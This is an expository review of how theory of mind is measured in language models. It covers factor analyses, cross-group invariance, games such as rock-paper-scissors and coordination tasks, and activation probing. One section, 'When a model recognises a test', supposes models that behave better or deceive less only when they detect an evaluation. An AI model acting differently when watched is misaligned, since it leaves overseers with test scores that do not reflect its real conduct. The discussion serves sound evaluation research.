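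Weak correlations between people's scores on different theory of mind tests count against the idea that some people are generally good at theory of mind and others generally bad at it, but they are weaker evidence about how many mechanisms each person has. Suppose every adult multiplies by the same method and makes mistakes only when distracted. Scores on two multiplication tests taken on different days would hardly correlate, even though both test multiplication. Similarly, adults could all use one system for reasoning about minds and differ mainly in how carefully they read the questions.

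The most popular reply is that theory of mind exists but consists of several abilities. Bloom and German had already made part of this case in 2000. They argued that a child needs more than theory of mind to pass a false-belief test, because the child also has to follow the story, remember it and understand the question. They also argued that a child can have a theory of mind without being able to reason about false beliefs, since children who fail the test still understand a good deal about what people want and intend. On their view, the test is a clever but difficult measure of one part of the ability, so a child's score could easily be a poor guide to how well the child reads faces.

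François Quesque and Yves Rossetti questioned whether some of the tests measure theory of mind at all in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020). *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) summarises their two criteria. A proper test must require people to distinguish someone else's mental state from their own knowledge, and must rule out simpler explanations of a right answer, such as learned associations. According to Montgomery and colleagues, Quesque and Rossetti thought that false-belief tests and the Strange Stories meet these criteria, while the Eyes test can be solved by recognising expressions and the moving triangles by recognising patterns of movement.

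This predicts that the Strange Stories and the false-belief test should group together and the triangles should not. In the students' results, all three tests grouped together, perhaps because they all involve following characters through a short plot. Results for children are also mixed. Montgomery and colleagues cite a study of 466 schoolchildren in which false-belief tests, the Strange Stories and the Eyes test formed a single group. They also cite Hayward and Homer, who found a correlation of 0.06 between a false-belief test and the Strange Stories in 107 children, some of whom had trouble understanding the stories.

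Theory of mind plausibly has several components, but psychologists do not agree on what they are. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, say it is not even settled whether theory of mind is a single entity. Trott and colleagues go further and argue that if the tests do not correlate with each other or with social behaviour, there is little reason to keep one name for everything they measure. They suggest giving the same set of tests to people and to language models and checking whether the tests converge in either group.

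### From correlations to factors

Once there are more than a few tests, a table of correlations becomes hard to read. Nineteen tests have 171 correlations. Factor analysis tries to explain them all by a small number of unobserved variables, called latent factors:

$$x = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the list of a test-taker's scores, and $\eta$ (eta) is the shorter list of their levels on the factors. $\Lambda$ (lambda) is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each factor is connected to each test. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the part of the scores that the factors do not explain, including random error and anything peculiar to one test. Each score is therefore a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities, plus the unexplained part.

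For example, suppose two theory of mind tests load 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and have nothing else in common. If all variables have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the tests. If the second test instead loads 0.7 on a different factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, the predicted correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. Researchers look for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Convergent validity then means that the theory of mind tests load highly on the same factor, and discriminant validity means that the working memory tests do not.

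In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests belong to which factor and checks whether the data fit. In an exploratory analysis, the computer works out all the loadings and the researcher names the factors afterwards, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An exploratory analysis also has no unique answer, because one big factor and a few small ones can usually describe the same correlations as well as several medium-sized factors that correlate with each other. A claim that one factor "explains 70%" of the variance therefore depends partly on which description the researcher chose.

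### The first factor analyses of language models

Ryan Burnell and colleagues made the first such attempt for language models in 2023. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, they analysed the scores of 29 models and named three factors, which were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns notes that this three-factor model fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum, which is not too surprising with so few language models.

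David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) ran a confirmatory factor analysis on test scores from 591 language models. They first tried factors from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends as a starting point, but could not get an acceptable fit. They then found that a statistical model with a general factor, on which every test loaded heavily, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fit the data. The general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores.

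In both studies, each test correlated strongly with almost all the others, at 0.56 on average in the first study and 0.73 in the second. Models' scores agree very well across tests of quite different things, while people's scores barely agree across tests of theory of mind alone. The models' results show the high convergence and low discrimination described at the end of the multitrait-multimethod example.

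### When size explains the agreement

Much of this agreement may simply reflect the size of the models. To see how much, one can calculate the partial correlation, which is roughly the correlation that would remain among models of the same size. For two tests $x$ and $y$ and the logarithm of model size $s$, it is

$$r_{xy \cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xs}^2)(1 - r_{ys}^2)}}.$$

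Suppose two theory of mind tests correlate 0.7 with each other, and each correlates 0.8 with log size. Then

$$r_{xy \cdot s} = \frac{0.7 - 0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.17.$$

Apparently strong agreement between tests has sometimes nearly vanished. Kosinski's correlation of 0.98 between two kinds of false-belief story is open to doubt because it came from eleven models ranging from the tiny GPT-1 to GPT-4. Across such a range, scores on a spelling test and a geography test would probably have correlated strongly too.

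Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Montgomery and colleagues therefore recommend a narrow age range. The equivalent for language models is to compare models of similar size.

But controlling for model size can remove too much. If larger models really are better at working out what people believe, some of the agreement lost in the correction reflects that ability. The partial correlation of 0.17 may therefore understate what the tests have in common. Even so, their agreement is hardly any evidence for theory of mind in particular, because a general improvement with size would have produced most of it. A fairer test is whether, after controlling for size in all three, the two tests agree with each other more than they agree with a test of another ability, such as arithmetic.

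### Building size into the model

To avoid mistaking size for an ability, Kearns put it into the equations explicitly. In the resulting "structured capabilities model", a model with $n$ parameters has abilities

$$\eta = w \log n + \zeta,$$

and its scores depend on these abilities as before, $x = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon$. The weights $w$ give the effect of size on each ability, and $\zeta$ (zeta) is the part of the abilities that size does not explain. Kearns also stretched the scale of the scores near the top, because accuracy levels off as it approaches 100%. On a test with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts for more than twice as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

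The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on nineteen multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which range from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of objects that people swap. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. The structured model instead produced three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and reasoning over several steps, and concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by model size.

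This conclusion goes too far. Kearns also ran a version with the stretched scores but without size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor had therefore disappeared before size entered the model. Size also does not explain all of the agreement between the tasks, since their average correlation was 0.64 and was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Better training data or instruction tuning could also raise scores on all the tasks, and parameter count does not measure either.

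The three factors also appear at different model sizes. As models get larger, they improve first on the counting tasks and last on the tasks with several steps. Tasks that models start to solve at about the same size tend to correlate for that reason alone, so the factors may partly reflect the tasks' difficulty rather than the kind of thinking they require.

Kearns's evidence that the structured model is better is mixed. Including size gave better results on two measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worse results on the measures of fit alone (0.978 with size and 0.984 without, on the index where Burnell and colleagues got 0.70). Kearns then hid one task at a time and predicted how the best-scoring models would do on it, using abilities estimated from the other eighteen. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured model, 1.47 with a rival method that summarises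 the scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 with size alone. So abilities estimated from other tasks are much more useful than size for predicting scores on a new task. The structured model's advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

### Do psychologists' groupings predict anything?

None of these studies set out to test theory of mind. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models written versions of thirteen classic psychological tasks. They grouped the tasks by origin into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events), social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own answers). The social reasoning group consisted of two theory of mind tasks, one using false-belief stories and the other using nested questions about what characters think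 others think.

Model size again explained some, but not all, of the general difference between models. Hou and colleagues calculated the first principal component of the thirteen scores, which is the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for 39% of the variance and correlated 0.80 with log model size. When they removed the effect of size from every task, the first component accounted for 27%.

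They then tested whether the five groups mean anything for models. If working memory is a real ability of language models, a model's score on one working memory task should help predict its score on another, over and above how good the model is in general. The test went like this:

1. Leave out one family of related models, such as all the Llama models.
2. Using the other families, learn to predict each task score from the first principal component of the other twelve tasks.
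3. Add the average score on the other tasks in the same group as a second predictor.
4. Predict the scores of the family left out, and see whether the extra predictor reduces the error.

The error fell by 3.0% with the psychologists' groups (95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%), so they may not have helped. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the thirteen tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups. Sorting the tasks by the kind of response they require gave no reliable improvement either.

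To check whether the test could have detected groups of related abilities, Hou and colleagues simulated models whose abilities were grouped about as strongly as those of the people in one large study. In 97 of 100 simulations, the true groups ranked among the best 5% of all groupings. The null result therefore makes it unlikely that all five groups hold together that strongly in the real models. But if only one group did, the test could easily have missed it.

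Tasks in some of the groups might also disagree for a simpler reason, which is that tasks can lose what they had in common when researchers turn them into text. In the human version of one working memory task, people hear or see a list of digits and repeat it from memory. The digits were still in the models' input while they answered, so their version was closer to copying. Hou and colleagues say clearly that their results do not show that models lack the abilities in question.

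For theory of mind the result settles very little. The analysis pooled all five groups, and Hou and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two theory of mind tasks on its own. The pair might agree well while the other groups do not, or the other way round. The false-belief stories were also too easy to be of much use here. Depending on how the researchers presented them, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models got every main question right, and a test cannot rank models that all have full marks. (The models still averaged only 77% on the false-belief questions, against 98% for people, because some of the weaker ones did badly.)

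A high correlation between false-belief scores and scores on the nested questions about minds should be compared with the correlation between false-belief scores and the control questions, which cover plain facts in the same stories. If both correlations were 0.6, the most likely explanation would be that some models read stories better than others. If the correlation were 0.6 with the nested questions but 0.2 with the control questions, that would be evidence that the two theory of mind tasks share something the factual questions don't measure.

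### The same test in people and models

Suppose that someone did find a theory of mind factor in people and another in models. It would still be unclear whether the test measures the same thing in both. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. It is easiest to state by adding an intercept $\tau_g$ (tau) to the factor model, for the score that a member of group $g$ gets when their level on the factor is zero:

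$$x = \tau_g + \Lambda_g\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Invariance comes in degrees. At a minimum, the same tests should belong to the same factors in both groups. If the loadings $\Lambda_g$ are also equal, a given difference in ability produces the same difference in scores among models as among people. Comparing an average model with an average person requires equal intercepts too. Suppose that each extra unit of ability adds 10 points in both groups, but that with zero units people score 20 and models score 30, because models have read many similar stories. A model with zero units of ability and a person with one unit will then both score 30.

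We have little evidence on whether different tests of theory of mind meet even the minimum standard of agreement. For working memory and cognitive control, Hou and colleagues compared their models with 345 people who did five of the tasks. Scores on tasks from the same group correlated more strongly in people than in the models, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Personality research shows that a test can work well for people and still fail with language models. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2025), Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg gave two established personality questionnaires to people and to three language models, and compared the factors behind the answers. They found that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the traits may not exist in models at all. Researchers can still add up a model's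 answers to get a score for a trait such as agreeableness, but they can't justify interpreting that score as they would for a person. This result does not necessarily apply to theory of mind tests, because they have right answers and personality questionnaires do not.

Researchers can also test individual items. An item shows differential item functioning if people and models of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. Ability can't be observed directly, so researchers usually match test-takers on total score and compare how they do on the item. Suppose 90% of the people who scored 30 out of 40 on a false-belief test solved the story with the transparent bag, but only 20% of the models with that score did. The odds of success are 9 to 1 for the people and 1 to 4 for the models, so the people's odds are 36 times as high. To reach the same total, the models must have done better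 than the people on other items, perhaps the standard stories that appear all over the internet.

This comparison assumes that the total score means the same thing in both groups, so it can only find items that are unusual compared with the rest. If familiarity with the plots helps models equally on all forty stories, no item will stand out. An item that does stand out may still be fair. The transparent-bag item, for example, might test a part of theory of mind that people have and the models lack.

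The comparison between GPT-4 and six-year-old children treats equal average scores as equal ability. This is justified only under the strictest of these conditions, that the loadings and intercepts are the same for both, and nobody has shown that they are. Checking this would require giving the same stories to a large sample of children and a large sample of models that differ in more than size.

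## Whether test scores predict behaviour in interaction

Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts behaviour that matters outside the test. For example, a hospital might need a model that notices when a patient has misunderstood a diagnosis and explains it again in other words, whereas predicting where Maxi will look for his chocolate is useful only as a test. To estimate criterion validity, researchers measure the outcome separately and check whether models with higher test scores also do better on it. This is one way to support the step that Kane calls extrapolation.

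If a false-belief test measures theory of mind, its score should predict how well a model takes account of people's beliefs when its task requires this. The score need not predict whether the model is kind or honest, because theory of mind helps a con artist as much as a nurse. The model's handling of users' beliefs is hard to measure in real use, since someone would have to read many conversations and judge what each user believed. Researchers therefore mostly use games and simulated tasks in which a model's success depends on how it responds to another player. These results leave open whether success in a game carries over to a real setting such as a hospital.

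### Predicting a move and answering it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The benchmarks measure how well a model predicts what others think or do.
2. Anyone who lets a model act needs to know how well it adapts its own behaviour to the people or programs it deals with.
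3. For people, a test of prediction is a reasonable guide to this, because someone who predicts another person's action will normally use the prediction when deciding what to do.
4. Language models are not reliably consistent in this way, so a model can predict an action correctly and then behave as if it had not.
5. A model's score for prediction therefore does not show how well it will adapt.

Literal theory of mind means predicting others, and functional theory of mind means adapting to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference the knowing-doing gap. Functional theory of mind is a purely behavioural standard, because a model can meet it without explicitly representing its partner's mind.

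Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. They measured literal theory of mind by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicted, and functional theory of mind by its regret, the reward it missed by not playing perfectly:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^* - r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is the reward the best possible player would get. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best player wins every round and a random player averages 0, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

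| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

In rock-paper-scissors, LLaMA-2 70B correctly predicted its partner's next move almost every time, but still played about as badly as if it had chosen at random.

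Playing each move a third of the time is the game's Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues argue that this strategy makes sense against the worst possible opponent, but most of the people a chatbot deals with are not trying to exploit it, and this partner made the same move a hundred times in a row.

A more serious problem is that some of the regret measures something other than theory of mind, as one of Riemer and colleagues' own follow-up experiments shows. They told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what its partner was about to play. A player who knows that rock is coming needs only the rules of the game to choose paper, yet the model's regret was still 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed earning as much as possible. The simple learning program, which had to work out the partner's habit for itself, had a regret of 0.08. Riemer and colleagues take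 this as further evidence that models do not act rationally on what they know. They suspect the model has trouble reasoning over a long record of play, and its regret did fall to 0.10 when they removed the table of payoffs from the prompt.

A model can also act well while predicting its partner poorly. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a regret of only 0.07 but predicted just 64% of its partner's moves. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.54, so its stated predictions were a poor guide to how it chose its moves.

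These results support the fourth premise for the models tested. The third premise is less secure than it looks, because Riemer and colleagues assume it and people's scores on different theory of mind tests correlate only weakly. Whether the tests are "broken" also depends on how the model is used. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough when a model only gives information to people who make the decisions themselves.

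### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Scores can differ even between two kinds of answer on the same test. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested answers three questions, each of which it could guess correctly half the time: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

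| Model | What Mary knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the table now mostly shows what used to be difficult. GPT-4o nearly always answered that Mary did not know about the mould, but then usually judged it unreasonable for her to pay. When Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about Mary's knowledge into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on predicting what she would do and from 25% to 84% on judging whether it was reasonable. The model could state the relevant fact but was not using it in its other answers. However, the reminder also hints that Mary's knowledge matters, and working that out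 is part of the task.

Scores far below 50% suggest that the models were consistently answering a different question. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "reasonable given what she knew", as Gu and colleagues intend, or "a good idea, given the mould". The question about what Mary will do is not ambiguous in this way, so results on it are better evidence of a real gap. Oddly, many models answer the same kind of question well when it is about where Maxi will look. Three of the models scored higher at judging behaviour on stories about misleading containers, and Gu and colleagues suggest that these stories may resemble the Smarties test in their training data.

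In Riemer and colleagues' terms, all three questions test literal theory of mind, because the model never has to act. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) made models act. Their agents share a simulated house, where each knows some private facts, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs in, but only its partner can reach that cabinet. The agents succeed if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows, so they have both a literal and a functional score for the same task.

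On the harder half of the benchmark, seven models on average answered 45.0% of the questions about knowledge correctly and completed 5.2% of the tasks. No model completed any task in all three attempts. On the standard half, the same models averaged 19.1% on the questions and 18.7% on the tasks, and five of the seven scored at least as high on the tasks as on the questions.

The large gap on the hard half therefore doesn't describe these models in general. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked from examples, and recent models had failed 90% of them (80% for the standard half). As with ExploreToM's stories, choosing tasks that models fail tends to lower their scores, but here it affects the scores for acting more directly than those for answering.

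### Guessing what an opponent expects

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents in two games. The agents were separate runs of four models (DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), so the large sample provides a lot of evidence about those four but little about language models in general.

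In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and took into account what the employee had come to expect from it. Some of the agents were prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

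| Player | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, asked to predict first | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did not differ reliably from people. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half when it had to make predictions, but most of those predictions were wrong, so better knowledge of the employer's mind is very unlikely to explain the increase.

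A likelier reason is that the prompt made DeepSeek less predictable. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and almost never changed its choice, so an employer could easily learn the pattern and punish it. When it had to predict first, it worked in about 40% of rounds. Across the eight groups, those that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.74, although eight groups are too few to estimate this well. An agent could thus improve its payoff just by becoming harder to predict, so payoff is no purer a measure of theory of mind than the percentage of right answers.

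Sohail and colleagues therefore also tried to infer each player's strategy from the choices themselves. They wrote several possible strategies as equations. A reinforcement learner repeats whatever has paid well and ignores the opponent. A player using "fictitious play" keeps a running estimate of how likely the employer is to inspect:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(o_t - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the estimate before round $t$, $o_t$ is 1 if the employer inspects and 0 if not, and $\eta$ is the speed of learning. If the estimate is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.3, an inspection raises it to 0.65. "Influence play" adds a correction for the effect of the player's own choices on the employer. An employee who has worked for several rounds running may expect the employer to relax, and so decide to shirk.

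For each group, the researchers fitted $\eta$ and the other parameters to the choices, then compared how well each strategy predicted choices left out of the fitting. Influence play gave the best predictions for people and GPT-5, and for Gemini and GPT-4.1 when those two models had to predict first.

The best-fitting strategy can still fit badly, so Sohail and colleagues also simulated the game using each best-fitting strategy and compared the results with the real ones. The simulations matched people's play well. Reinforcement learning fit DeepSeek best under the ordinary prompt, but the simulated player worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. For GPT-5, the simulation of influence play matched how often it worked and how much it earned, but the simulated player changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. GPT-5 chose somewhat like a player who considers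 its influence on the employer, but the comparison does not show that it reasoned that way.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to a fixed depth. The level-0 program did not model its opponent's reasoning, the level-1 program assumed a level-0 opponent, and the level-2 program assumed a level-1 opponent. To beat any of them, a player should reason exactly one level deeper. GPT-5 did better than people against every program. As the programs' depth increased, GPT-5's results improved, people's got slightly worse, and DeepSeek's fell sharply.

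GPT-5 did much better than LLaMA-2, which failed to beat a partner that only ever played rock, so the functional gap that Riemer and colleagues found is not a fixed property of language models. But GPT-5 had some advantages over people. It could reread a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had no record and three seconds per choice. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge the difference in records, which matters most against a deep reasoner, because a player has to work out that opponent's strategy from its past moves.

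### Making someone believe something

Predicting an opponent's choice is still partly a matter of observation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that people also use their understanding of minds to change what others believe, which it calls planning theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this that involves no talking. Their task in effect reverses the Sally-Anne story, since the model has to give Sally a false belief, for example by letting her see the marble go into the basket, sending her out of the room and then moving it.

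In each of 600 tasks, the model had to make characters hold one to three specified beliefs, some of them about other characters' beliefs. It could send characters in and out of rooms and move or alter objects. Forty people tried the same tasks using a click-and-drag display. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the people, but its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

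Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of every task, in which the events had already happened and the model had to report what everyone believed. The two versions provide something close to a direct estimate of criterion validity. For the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, their counts give these percentages:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Succeeded by acting | Succeeded by acting, where it had answered correctly | Succeeded by acting, where it had not |
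|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

Someone choosing among these four models by their answers would pick Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst at acting, and reject GPT-5, the best. The other two models, both older versions of Claude Haiku, answered at most 10% of the items correctly and almost never succeeded by acting. Across all six models, the correlation between answering and acting is about 0.8. The questions separated very weak models from strong ones but were useless for ranking the strong ones.

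Knowing which items a model had answered correctly helped only a little in predicting whether it would succeed by acting. With a correct answer, the chance of success rose from 31% to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 73% to 82% for GPT-5. On 74 tasks, GPT-5 produced the required beliefs but answered a question about them incorrectly. Slater and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that models may find a task easier when they have to act because developers increasingly train them as agents.

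The characters in these tasks always go where the model sends them, whereas a real person might object, come back early, or wonder why someone keeps asking them to leave the kitchen.

### Choosing the same word

Cooperation often depends on what each side knows about the other. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate this way by choosing whatever stands out to both of them, which is now called a Schelling point. Rocca and colleagues varied what stood out by changing what the players knew.

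Suppose one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the list is "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's job, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both jobs. If only the tailor knows the other's job, both should pick "scalpel", the only word the surgeon has a reason to choose. If neither knows the other's job, Rocca and colleagues expect them to settle on "bicycle", which relates to neither job.

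Each of fourteen models played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect when both players knew each other's jobs and when only one did. It struggled when neither knew, unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. When only one player knew, most other models made the expected match in only 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would do so about 6% of the time. In many of the failures, the player who knew more chose as if its partner knew as much.

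The scoring depends heavily on the researchers' idea of the right choice. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches", and a surgeon who sees "fabric" could reason the same way. Their choices would match for a good reason, but not on the word the researchers expected. Rocca and colleagues have not yet given the game to people, so nobody knows whether people would choose "bicycle". Because each model played only against itself, two copies may agree because they share a quirk, which would not help with a human partner.

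### Theory of mind or planning?

An obvious objection to all these tests is that acting requires planning and memory as well as an understanding of other minds. A model that correctly infers what its partner believes may still lose track of its messages or run out of moves. Interactive tests involve more of these auxiliary demands than a short story does. *ToMAS (2026)*, a pilot benchmark built from cases in which groups of models failed to work together, acknowledges that some such failures come from the rules of communication, the tools or the design of the system, and are unrelated to beliefs.

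Evidence supports the objection. Llama-3 70B lost rounds of rock-paper-scissors even after learning what its partner would play. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, both people and models did worse as the number of beliefs to arrange increased. When Juneja and colleagues generated tasks without one of their checks, 51% were physically unsolvable, even for agents that knew everything.

That check is also the best available answer to the objection. Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues give every agent all the private information and test whether the agents can complete the task. If the agents fail, the difficulty lies in moving around the house or handling objects, and the researchers discard the task. Later failures on the accepted tasks must then involve differences in what the agents know.

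This check still does not isolate theory of mind, because agents that share all their information hardly need to send messages. It therefore also removes the need to decide which message to send first and remember who can receive it. In one failure, only one agent knew which table to use. It wrote to a partner it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach. Juneja and colleagues attribute this failure, like 37 of the 40 they examined, to losing track of who knows what, but the agent could equally have forgotten the rules about messages.

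A fairer control would require as many moves and messages without making the agents work out what the others know. For example, an agent might have to pass on three facts in a set order to partners named in its instructions. If a model managed this and failed only when it had to decide who needed which fact, poor planning or memory would be an unlikely explanation. In a rough version of this comparison by Slater and colleagues, all the models and the human participants did better on goals about the state of the world than on goals about beliefs, so reasoning about beliefs seems to add some difficulty of its own.

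GPT-5 did about as well at causing beliefs as at answering questions about them, which also counts against the idea that acting is always harder.

### When a model recognises a test

Using a test score to predict how a model will behave in later use assumes that it behaves in much the same way in both settings. This may be false if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Slater and colleagues cite evidence that models often can, from a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues titled "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated". A false-belief story is especially easy to recognise as a test, since people rarely ask a chatbot where Sally will look for her marble except to test it.

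Suppose a model tracks beliefs carefully when it recognises a test, answering 95% of questions correctly, but carelessly otherwise, answering 60% correctly. If it recognises 80% of the test items, it will score $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$. In ordinary conversations, where there is no test to recognise, it will get 60% right. Repeating the test would produce 88% again, so the score would be reliable but would still be a poor predictor of how well the model tracks beliefs in conversation.

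A model might also create false beliefs less readily during a test than in use, because it has learned that testers disapprove of deception. Every model that Slater and colleagues tested was worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. They call this a positive signal for safety, and it may be, but a model that held back only during the test would produce the same pattern.

They saw no sign that any model had detected their test and changed its behaviour, and they conclude that this is not a risk to their results. That seems too confident, because they also say that there are no established tools for investigating the problem, and a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Interactive tests are not obviously harder for a model to recognise than stories, because their scenarios can also be unrealistic, such as a hotel where one guest has to believe that another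 guest believes something about the minibar.

Researchers could put the same misunderstanding into a story that is obviously a test and into an ordinary-looking conversation, then compare how often the model takes it into account. If the conversation is longer or vaguer than the story, a lower score may only mean that the conversation is harder to follow, so researchers should also test people on both versions. If people do equally well on both and the model does much worse in the conversation, a hospital deciding whether to use the model should not rely on its story score.

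## What the model's internal workings can add

Stories and games show what a model answers or does, but not how it produces that behavior. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see how the answer changes, if at all. This matters for construct validity because a right answer supports a claim about theory of mind only if the process behind it is the kind the test was meant to detect. In the robot that passes the mirror test, for example, finding a detector for red dots would largely settle whether passing shows self-recognition. Language models are much harder to inspect, but researchers have begun to find out what happens inside them when they process a false-belief story.

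### Reading activations and changing them

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. At first these numbers encode little more than the token itself, but later layers add information about the context. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute the probability of each possible next token.

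Information moves between tokens through small components called attention heads, and a layer usually has dozens of them. For each token, a head compares a short list of numbers, called the query, with a similar list, called the key, for every earlier token. It then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match the query best. In "Anna dropped the cup because she", a head might copy information about Anna to the token "she".

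To find out what the activations contain, researchers use a method called probing. They train a simple statistical model, the probe, to predict some fact about the text from the activations $x$:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are values that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If the probe is right about new texts, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it to produce its answers.

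Causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change some activations while the model runs, often by replacing them with activations from a different text, and check whether the answer changes as their theory predicts.

### Information that does not reach the answer

The early study *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) probed Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The story is followed by a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." One set of probes used the model's activations to predict whether the sentence was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think so. To get Noor's view right, a probe needs activations that combine what she saw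 with which milk the sentence names.

Many heads contained enough information to tell whether the sentence was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at telling whether Noor believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Despite having this information, the model got only 33% of the false-belief questions right when choosing between two answers, compared with 95% of the true-belief ones.

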